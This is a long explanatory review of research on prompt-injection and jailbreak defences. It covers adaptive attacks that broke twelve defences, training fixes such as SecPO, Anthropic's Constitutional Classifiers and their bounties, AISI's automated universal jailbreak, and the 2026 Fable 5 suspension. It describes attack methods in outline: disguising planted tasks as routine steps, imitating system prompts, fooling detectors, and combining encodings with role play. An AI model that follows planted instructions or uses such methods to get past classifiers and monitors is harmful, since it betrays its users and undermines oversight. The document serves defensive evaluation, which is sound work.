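PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign did well against the fixed attack but badly against the search, which is the failure the study is best known for. On Gemini, Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor were hardly better than no defence, even against the fixed template.

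The fixed attack failed every time on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A new defence tested only on that model and against that attack would get a perfect score even if it did nothing.

### Why the assumptions failed

Spotlighting marks text from outside sources so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Both rely on a planted instruction conflicting with the user's request, and on the model following the user once it can tell the two apart. Many successful attacks avoided this conflict by presenting the planted task as a routine step towards what the user wanted, which repeating the request doesn't expose. RPO uses a protective prompt optimised in advance, but an attacker can optimise against a fixed prompt too, and Nasr and colleagues bypassed it.

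Nasr and colleagues' Gemini results support their claim that defences based on prompting offered no improvement over an undefended model. On GPT-5 Mini, however, the search succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting. Each figure comes from a single run of a search whose results vary a lot, so the difference may be due to chance.

The training defences, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, had both learnt from simple attacks written beforehand. StruQ puts trusted instructions and outside data in separate, clearly marked parts of the input and trains the model to obey only the instructions. The reinforcement learning attack got past it in every case tested, mostly by imitating the style of a system prompt. MetaSecAlign trains the model to prefer answers that ignore planted instructions. Its designers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search attack reached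 96%. The search needed a median of 37 queries for its first success, compared with 14 against the ordinary Llama model, so the training did slow the attack.

Three of the four filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard) are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Model Armor, is a Google product whose design is not public. A filter of this kind works only if planted instructions look different from ordinary text. Many of the planted instructions that succeeded read like dull office notes, without openly harmful or commanding language, and a filter strict enough to block them would also block many real ones. PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but with it Gemini completed only 39% of ordinary tasks instead of 74%. According to Nasr and colleagues, all the filters substantially reduced usefulness, though PromptGuard lowered Gemini's completion rate by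 only two percentage points, probably because it rarely blocked anything.

Data Sentinel and MELON depend on information the attacker isn't supposed to have. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the outside text. If the detector doesn't repeat the key, something in the text must have distracted it. This assumes that any text able to redirect the main model will also stop the detector from repeating the key. Nasr and colleagues rewarded their attacker both for redirecting the main model and for getting the detector to repeat the key. The attacker failed at first, then found a few examples that partly worked and quickly refined them. The successful texts redefined the user's task instead of telling the model to drop it. They made a model that was supposed to classify sentiment detect spam instead, or the reverse, with over 80% accuracy, about the same as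 with no defence. Data Sentinel's designers had also tried adaptive attacks, including GCG, and reported that their detector missed almost nothing.

MELON runs the model twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the model makes the same tool calls in both runs, they must have come from the text the tools returned. On Llama-3.3 70B, a search that used no information about MELON's design succeeded 76% of the time because it found, by chance, texts that worked only in the real run. When the attacker knew the design, it soon wrote texts that made the model behave differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%. Keeping the design secret therefore lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, a benefit that is lost once the design is public.

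*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of these prompt injection defences share one mistake. They check whether the outside text looks or behaves like an attack, when they should check whether the model's next action follows from the user's task. The attacker can rewrite the text until it passes, but can't change the user's task.

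He and colleagues also retested seven of the twelve defences on two small models. On Qwen3-4B, the success rate of the most effective attack on each defence rose from an average of 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. These increases are much smaller than those in the 2025 study, and may still be too large because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive ones ran on 40 that the researchers had picked out as vulnerable. The result still supports the earlier one, since PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign again looked strong against fixed attacks but failed in up to half of the adaptive cases.

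### Over 500 people against a search program

The competition drew more than 500 participants. They typed text into a box, watched the assistant's reasoning and tool calls as it read, and then revised the text. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. A successful entry earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens it used, so people had a reason to keep shortening texts that already worked.

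Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search program on 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with 800 queries each. This is often a fair comparison for a company, because many attackers may well be working on its product at once. But it doesn't show that a single person is better than the program, because hundreds of people took part and the search ran only once. The researchers expect that restarting the search would help considerably. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

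In the competition, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. A filter can't make the model behind it easier to fool. More likely, the rates depend on who took part and how often they resubmitted a winning text with a few words removed. Submission rates are therefore a poor way to compare defences. A very low rate also doesn't show that a defence held. On one travel task, the success rate against GPT-5 rounded to 0.0% with and without a filter, yet the paper reports that participants beat every challenge.

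### What the study can support

Nasr and colleagues draw four lessons: small fixed test sets are misleading, automated attacks can break a defence but can't prove that it is robust, human attackers are still worth employing, and models used as judges can be unreliable. An unreliable judge also matters during an attack, because the attacker optimises whatever the judge rewards. In one run against StruQ, the attacking model repeated a phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo it. This raised the score but gave no evidence about whether the defence worked.

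The second lesson is that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", in the paper's words. The main thing to check is therefore how hard the evaluators tried to break the defence.

The study's success rates come from four benchmarks and several base models, so they don't rank the twelve defences. The attacker also had more information than most real ones. When attacking filters, for example, the search had access to the filter's confidence score, which showed how close each attempt had come. And 800 queries with full feedback is more than someone attacking a stranger's email assistant is likely to get, since they may never find out what the assistant did. But most successful searches needed far fewer queries. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median was between 13 and 46, depending on the defence. An attacker can also practise on their own copy of a product.

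The effect of repeating an attack varies between models. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a later model than those in the 2025 study. In coding environments, adaptive prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time. Some test cases must therefore be much harder than others, and repetition helps the attacker less on those.

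Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers. They doubt that adding more filters solves the problem, because their attacks kept working when they combined several. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) are more optimistic about combining defences. They evaluated 19 jailbreak attacks and 15 defences and found that well-chosen combinations gave substantial safety with little loss of usefulness. The two findings are compatible because Luo and Han chose attacks that did well on undefended models and allowed between 5 and 80 queries per request, depending on the type of attack. A developer who mostly worries about people copying jailbreaks from the internet can learn more from their results than from the 2025 study. Some of those jailbreaks now work less often than asking directly, including three well-known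 role-play prompts that succeeded at most 1% of the time on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

### MetaSecAlign's designers respond

Sizhe Chen, the lead author of StruQ and MetaSecAlign, has accepted that adaptive attacks break MetaSecAlign. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for this failure and try to address both. Chawin Sitawarin, a co-author of *SecPO*, also worked on the 2025 study.

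The first reason lies in the training objective. Take a clean input $x$ and a version $x'$ with an instruction planted in it. Let $y^+$ be an answer to the user's request and $y^-$ an answer to the planted one. MetaSecAlign's training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x')}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x')} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x')}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x')}\right)$$

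where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ the undefended model it started from, $\beta$ a constant, and $\sigma$ a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. The fractions measure how far the new model has moved from the old one on the poisoned input. But the old model readily obeys planted instructions, so $\pi_0(y^- \mid x')$ is high, and the new model earns credit for doing only somewhat better. The objective keeps the new model close to a bad example.

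An ideal model would treat the poisoned input exactly as the undefended model treats the clean one:

$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(\cdot \mid x') = \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)$$

Nobody has such a model, but the trainers planted the instruction themselves, so they have the clean input and can calculate the right-hand side. SecPO therefore replaces $x'$ with $x$ in the two denominators and changes nothing else. The undefended model is very unlikely to answer a planted request that isn't in its input, so the new model has to give $y^-$ a much lower probability to reach the same ratio. In one comparison on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the old objective reduced the log-probability of insecure answers to about −400 and the new one to about −700.

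The second reason is that MetaSecAlign was trained only on weak attacks written in advance. Chen and colleagues instead use PAIR during training, with up to 240 attempts, to find strong attacks for the model to learn from. R2D2 used the same sort of adversarial training, but with GCG instead of a search that rewrites text.

With both changes, a model based on Qwen3.6-27B carried out 8.8% of planted tasks on AgentDojo when the attack from the 2025 study had 800 attempts at each task. MetaSecAlign carried out 78.8%. Across three adaptive attacks, the highest rates were 13.3% for the new model and 94.0% for MetaSecAlign. The changes did not noticeably reduce the model's usefulness on nine benchmarks. Chen and colleagues tested their own defence, and in their main threat model the attacker cannot access the weights, but they have released the model so that others can attack it.

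In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), much the same group, tried a different training signal. They point out that a model often answers both the user and the attacker in one response, so it learns little from a single grade for the whole response. In their method, the model being trained responds to a poisoned input, and the original model, given only the clean input, then scores every token of that response. Tokens that serve the attacker score badly because they have no basis in the clean input.

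They tested the result with PISmith, which trains a separate attacking model against each target, and allowed it ten attempts per example. PISmith succeeded on 9.0% of examples against it, compared with 94.0% against MetaSecAlign. A simpler adaptive attack had succeeded only 5.5% of the time against MetaSecAlign, so an attack described as adaptive may still be a weak test. *PISmith* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a smaller version of MetaSecAlign, which held up well against fixed and search-based attacks but not against a trained attacker. Nasr and colleagues had broken the larger version with search alone, on a different benchmark.

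Peng and colleagues also say that their model's security carries over to assistants that use tools, because it scored 4.7% on AgentDojo. This is weak evidence because the test used the fixed template. MetaSecAlign scored 5.5% with that template but 78.8% on the same benchmark in the adaptive test by Chen and colleagues.

### Other new defences

He and colleagues built a defence based on their own diagnosis. It trains the model to check after each tool result whether its next action follows from the user's task. Another model supplies the training attacks and gets extra reward for strategies unlike its earlier ones, because an attacker rewarded only for success tends to find one trick and repeat it. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10% of the time against the defended models. But these tests used the 40-case subsets, where a result under 10% means at most three successes, and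 three out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of around 20%.

*MINE* (2026) tests another defence against an attacker who knows its algorithm and settings. MINE removes passages that look irrelevant to the user's question, so the attack plants two on-topic passages at opposite ends of each document. The attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on one set of documents and 23.20% on another. Unlike many papers, *MINE* includes an attack designed for its own defence, but it tries only one design. A real attacker would see which passages got through and write more like them.

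Nasr and colleagues deliberately left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the model plans its actions before it reads any outside text. Planted instructions can't change the plan, so the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. But these systems can't do tasks in which the right next step depends on what the model reads.

Narisetty and colleagues examine a wider family of systems that enforce rules outside the model. Ordinary software checks each action against a policy and blocks what the policy doesn't allow, even if an attack has manipulated the model. An attacker can't persuade this software, and so has to find a harmful action that the policy permits. They complain that most of the evidence for these systems comes from fixed attacks, as it once did for the twelve defences, so they tested one system, Progent, using a small open model. Progent cut the success rate of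 ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically for it reached only 2.6%. They rightly call this a single small data point, because they used one hand-written template and a weak model.

The same idea did well in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), where an automated attacker tried over hundreds of rounds to make a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary code checked the finished response, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Such a check suits this task because the defender knows exactly what the secrets are, much as Kim and colleagues knew which word they had forbidden. It is harder to write a rule that recognises a harmful email.

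### A stronger attacker

By 2026 the newest models had become much harder to attack with the methods of 2025. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report that fewer than 1% of attacks transferred from a large public competition now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, and that earlier attacks guided by language models have mostly stopped working too. They asked whether the models were secure or the attackers had fallen behind.

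They built a stronger attacker that runs several teams of AI agents at once, each starting with a different strategy. The agents test candidates, post notes for their teammates, read summaries of what other teams have learnt, and look up the best attempts. When a run succeeds, the system can save the approach for later runs.

The test used 100 invented scenarios in which the planted task was harmless and unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a health reading while the user was booking a tutor. A model may refuse to send money to a stranger because that looks like fraud, even if it has treated the planted text as a real instruction. Harmless tasks remove that reason to refuse, so they test only whether the model can tell planted instructions from real ones. They also make the success rates hard to compare with those of Nasr and colleagues, who used AgentDojo's more plainly hostile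 tasks. Google's protections outside the model were switched off for the test, so users of its products would have had more protection.

Even the most robust models followed some planted instructions from the strongest versions of the attacker, and every model became less resistant as the attacker became more capable. Several leading open-weight models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, resisted very poorly despite strong scores on ordinary benchmarks. Chen and colleagues' 8.8% comes from a test against the 2025 search, and their defence has not been tested against this attacker. Nasr and colleagues had warned designers not to treat that search as a target.

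## Constitutional Classifiers under sustained red-teaming

Nasr and colleagues bypassed every filter they attacked. Anthropic nevertheless uses filters as its main protection against weapons-related misuse, and it has paid outsiders to attack them for thousands of hours. The results are the strongest evidence in the defenders' favour.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) focus on preventing universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, rather than on refusing everything harmful. They count a jailbreak as universal if it gets detailed answers to the vast majority of queries in a domain. An untrained person trying to make such a weapon would need help with many steps and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a jailbreak that worked only occasionally would be of little use.

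### A written list and two classifiers

The system adds safeguard classifiers, separate models that read the main model's inputs or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. To train them, the developer first writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of forbidden and permitted content. The chemical-weapons version forbids content on acquiring and producing restricted chemicals and permits content such as school chemistry and common medicines.

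A language model with no refusal training then writes requests in every category and answers to them. Programs produce more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining all three. For the version that outsiders attacked, a language model also wrote new attacks based on descriptions of old ones. Adding synthetic examples from the permitted list improved robustness by over 40%, probably because the classifier could then block more attacks without blocking more harmless requests.

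The input classifier reads the whole prompt. The output classifier scores the answer after every token and cuts it off once the score passes a threshold, so it has to predict from the start of an answer whether the whole will be harmful. Let $z_j$ be its raw score after token $j$, which $\sigma$ again maps to between 0 and 1. By late in training, the predicted probability of harm after $k$ tokens is

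$$p_k = \max_{j \le k}\; \sigma(z_j)$$

and the loss adds up the prediction errors over all $k$. The maximum reflects how the system works, since it can't take back a decision to stop. But it also means that only one token at a time supplies the training signal, which can make training unstable. The developers therefore begin with $\sigma(z_k)$ alone and move gradually to the maximum.

An output classifier makes many of the attacks in earlier sections less useful because it can block recognisable weapons instructions whether the request came as verse, in the past tense or with an optimised suffix. The attacker also has to get the model to disguise its answer, and the input classifier is trained to block prompts that try to set up a code for doing so.

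This approach covers far more prompts than human red-teamers can write, and the developer can extend it by adding a category or a rewriting technique. Sharma and colleagues found that robustness generally rose with classifier size, the amount of data and the number of rewriting techniques. They had turned to classifiers partly because training a model to refuse successful attacks did not generalise reliably, for example from text to code. However, people still choose the categories, and most of the rewriting techniques come from known jailbreaks. The classifier also stays the same after training until the developer replaces it.

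### The bug bounty

Anthropic invited 405 people, chosen from 800 applicants, to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The estimate may be too high because it relies partly on self-reported hours.

Each participant looked for a single method that would get answers to ten CBRN queries, for a reward of up to $15,000. They knew how the system was built, as Kerckhoffs' principle requires. An automated judge checked each answer for details that an unguarded model usually gives, and passed answers that got at least half the unguarded model's score. Participants could usually resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

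None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten queries, and nine succeeded on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gives, no report succeeded on more than five queries, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. One report at first seemed universal, but it relied on a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues set the report aside because the bug was a flaw in the implementation, though a real attacker could have exploited the same bug.

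Many of the most successful reports exploited the judge. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others produced very long answers that scored points through their length. Some of the successes therefore overstate how much dangerous help the model gave. But the results may also understate how vulnerable the classifiers were, because participants spent time fooling the judge that they could have spent finding a better way past the classifiers.

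Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote on his blog that he was disappointed by the focus on a single universal jailbreak, since a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The threshold matters because Anthropic's follow-up paper describes a universal jailbreak as one that works on "a majority of target queries", and the nine reports might count under that wording.

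Sharma and colleagues try to connect partial success with actual risk through a simple model of a project with $N$ steps, all of which must succeed. They assume that each step succeeds 95% of the time with full help from the model and 50% of the time with half the detail. Based on their best participant, they give the attacker full help on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest:

$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

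Over 50 steps, the chance of success is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, with an unguarded model, and $0.77^{50}$, or about 0.0002%, with the classifiers. The gap is this large because the calculation treats the steps as independent and allows no retries. A real attacker could ask again after a failed step, which is why Sharma and colleagues present the calculation only as an illustration.

The most serious limitation of the bounty is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That rate is too high for a commercial chatbot, and it is much easier to block attacks when the system can also refuse nearly half of ordinary traffic.

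### A cheaper version and its costs

The next version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and a constitution limited to chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested it on synthetic jailbreak prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement accompanying the paper, gives the number of prompts as about 10,000. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers.

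The test set included 5,681 prompts built with techniques absent from the classifiers' training data, so it tested more than recall of training examples, but the evaluation was still static. The developers also used the jailbreak prompts to choose the blocking thresholds, but there were so few thresholds that this probably inflated the result only slightly. In about 1.2% of attempts, the output classifier stopped the answer only after some harmful material had appeared.

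In a separate comparison, a random tenth of the prompts from the bounty succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training, 14% on the normal safety-trained model, 2% with an input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers. The rates are low even without a defence because participants had often softened the questions. Safety training alone evidently did little against prompts of this kind.

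In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, Claude refused about 19 more with the new version of the classifiers than without classifiers, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that was not statistically significant. The new version also required 23.7% more computation. It wrongly blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, but only 1.5% of those in an easier test, so it might annoy working chemists much more than students.

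### The public demonstration

In February 2025 Anthropic invited anyone to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers for a week. The task was to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counts 339 participants, all of whom passed at least the first question, and estimates that they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so on the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It considered another participant's method borderline because the method needed substantial changes for some questions and involved feeding the model parts of one answer. It did not count the other two participants' methods as universal. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

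The most successful strategies combined known techniques, including encoded text, role play and harmless names for dangerous substances. The classifiers had seen examples of these techniques in training, but combining them could still produce prompts that training had not covered, as with the combinations that Wei and colleagues tried in 2023.

According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. A participant who had passed seven questions still needed at least three hours of active work on the eighth. A jailbreak that works on every question in a test may therefore need more work before it succeeds on a new question, which is an obstacle for someone with dozens of questions.

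Anthropic also argues that the jailbreaks yielded much less detail than an unguarded model gave. This holds for seven of the eight questions, but on the eighth the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher, 4.8 against 4.4. Anthropic acknowledges that participants had no reason to improve an answer once it had passed, so the scores don't show how much detail a determined attacker could get.

The demonstration was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants learnt at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not block people who repeatedly triggered them. It chose these conditions to find weaknesses in one particular set of classifiers. The time limit made the demonstration harder, since a real attacker could take longer than a week.

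### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing exposed a gap between the two classifiers. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless-looking material for the model to reassemble, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt. The output classifier received only the answer, so it lacked the information needed to recognise the disguise.

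These tricks also make the model less capable, so an attacker would get considerably worse chemistry advice. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions in the hardest part of GPQA correctly, but only 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. But Cunningham and colleagues conclude from the difference between the two attacks that attackers can probably find disguises that reduce the model's accuracy even less.

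Their main remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It used about 50% more computation than the older pair. To reduce this, their next design uses a small classifier to screen every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because a flag leads to a closer check, not a refusal.

The final design replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which reuses the internal activations that Claude computes anyway while it writes. If $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$ across all layers, the probe's score is simply a weighted sum:

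$$z_t = w^\top \psi_t + b$$

During training, the developers average the scores over 16 tokens to get $\bar{z}_t$, so that one odd token can't set off an alarm. They also weight the error at each position in proportion to $\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a constant. Many harmful exchanges start harmlessly, and with this weighting a low score on the harmless part adds almost nothing to the total error, while a confident alarm in an exchange that is harmless throughout adds a lot.

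The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger exchange classifier, and the system then combines their scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe and the classifier together caught more stored jailbreaks than either did alone, because their mistakes were less similar than those of two ordinary classifiers. Anthropic adds that the probe is harder to fool because attackers can't easily manipulate Claude's internal states. This advantage depends on keeping the weights secret. Thompson and Sklar had the weights when they broke circuit breakers with an attack guided by internal activations.

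Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems in bounties with eight questions each. They call a jailbreak a high-risk vulnerability if it gets at least half the unguarded model's score on more than five of the eight questions. The table gives their results, with computation relative to their rebuilt version of the older system.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Of these, worked on all eight questions | Real traffic refused | Computation |
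|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest gain is the reduction in computation. Anthropic reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. It also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the earlier figure came from a small sample of conversations. The final system's refusal rate is only about a third lower than that of the rebuilt older system in the table, and both intermediate designs refused less often than the final one.

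The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. The rate was 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the older system. But if the two systems were equally easy to break, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the final system about 15% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rewards and replaced four of the questions between the earlier and later bounties, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

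No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system in 569,000 attempts. According to a footnote in the paper, however, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty may also have missed weaknesses in the final system, which attracted about a third as many attempts.

### Many flags before one success

In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an automated black-box search had found a universal jailbreak against Constitutional Classifiers. The search cost about $330 and took about 660,000 queries, on accounts exempt from banning. The announcement doesn't specify which generation of the classifiers AISI attacked.

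The $330 covers only running the search. AISI spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. AISI has also withheld the code and some details. It points out that the classifiers are meant to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets, and Anthropic likewise says its standard mainly concerns people with "relatively modest resources and expertise". This is a fair defence as long as attack tools like this stay difficult to build, but an attacker would need far less skill if someone released a working one.

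A search of this size is hard to hide from the company that runs the model. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues note in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the paper behind the announcement, that the search sets off many flags before it succeeds. A classifier that judges each exchange separately can't use those earlier flags, so it still classifies the successful prompt as harmless. They therefore recommend also monitoring for suspicious patterns across many queries.

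Bans could make such an attack considerably harder. If the classifiers flagged half of the 660,000 queries and the company closed each account after its hundredth flag, the attacker would use up about 3,300 accounts and would have to stop the company from linking them through payment details or similar prompts. The flag rate and the ban threshold are invented, but AISI agrees that repeated flags on a standard account would probably lead to a ban. Its exemption from bans was useful for testing the classifiers alone, but it means the result can't show how well the whole defence would have done.

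Counting flags also makes it easier to tell attackers from ordinary users. If the system wrongly flags 0.05% of queries, an ordinary user who sends 1,000 will set off 0.5 flags on average. If errors were independent, the chance of ten or more would be below one in a billion. But they aren't, and a toxicologist doing legitimate work may set off flags repeatedly. Anthropic lets organisations with such needs apply for access without the classifiers and vets them by hand. Attackers could steal the credentials of an exempt organisation, so Anthropic also has to watch for leaks.

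Anthropic also runs slower, more powerful classifiers on past traffic, where no user is waiting for an answer. The public version of its safeguards report gives no figure for how many attacks this catches. Monitoring is most useful while an attacker is still searching for a jailbreak. Someone who buys or copies a finished one may have no suspicious history, so Anthropic also pays vendors to watch public forums and black markets, and offers rewards of up to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks.

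Once Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can retrain its classifiers. It tested this on about 16,000 prompts from the earlier bounty. A language model wrote variations on the attacks from the first half of the period, and engineers trained a new classifier on them. The success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. The new classifier also blocked more harmless questions on a difficult biology test, 21.5%, up from 17.9%.

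Like the new suffixes in the Purple Problem, the later attacks were aimed at the old system. The experiment therefore shows only that a patch can block close variants of a known attack, which is valuable when a jailbreak is spreading online.

In May 2025, before AISI's result, Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. AISI warns that developers can't patch its search method as they would a single weakness, because an attacker can rerun it on the improved classifier, though Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed specific countermeasures. A patch still forces the attacker to start a new search, and if the company is monitoring, the attacker will again trigger many flags and lose more accounts.

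## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026

Anthropic also used layered defences for Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, but this time it worried mainly about cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations access to Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for defensive work. Everyone else got Fable 5, in which classifiers block what look like requests for help with an attack. Only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's full abilities, and within three days of the release the US government had acted on a report that someone had bypassed them.

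### The suspension

Anthropic's staff, the US government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before the release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, which the company defines as a method that very broadly bypasses the safeguards and unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. In its launch post, Anthropic admitted that the classifiers were stricter than ideal and would sometimes block harmless requests.

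On the night of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

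Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 that afternoon. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes this as an "is informed" requirement, meaning that the department directly notifies a company that it needs a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

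On 26 June, Commerce let named organisations use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic judges a jailbreak by what it unlocks. Its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an error near the boundary is unlikely to let anything dangerous through. The company calls this buffer a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic rates a jailbreak as minor if it only unlocks requests within this margin, and as narrow but harmful if it unlocks one dangerous behaviour. It rates Amazon's finding as minor.

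To support this, Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

That is good evidence that the answers in the report gave an attacker little they couldn't get elsewhere, but much weaker evidence about what the technique could have produced for someone else. A flaw that every model can find is an easy one, so finding it can't show whether the bypass also unlocks the abilities that only Mythos 5 has. To find out, a tester would have to use the technique on tasks that the weaker models fail. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capabilities, but doesn't describe a test of this kind.

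Anthropic is also an interested party, since the order took its newest product off the market. In its 12 June statement it mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and it did not mention the exploit code until its account of 30 June. The omission may have been innocent, because on the first day the company had only verbal evidence from the government and a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

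Some support comes from outside the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders normally ask. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, but she gave her judgement on the record. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, its view is hard to reconcile with the department's decision to act.

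The government's case is harder to assess because most of it comes from unnamed people. Officials told Anthropic there was a national security threat but, according to Anthropic, gave no details in their letter. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated, and that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. An administration official said other models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

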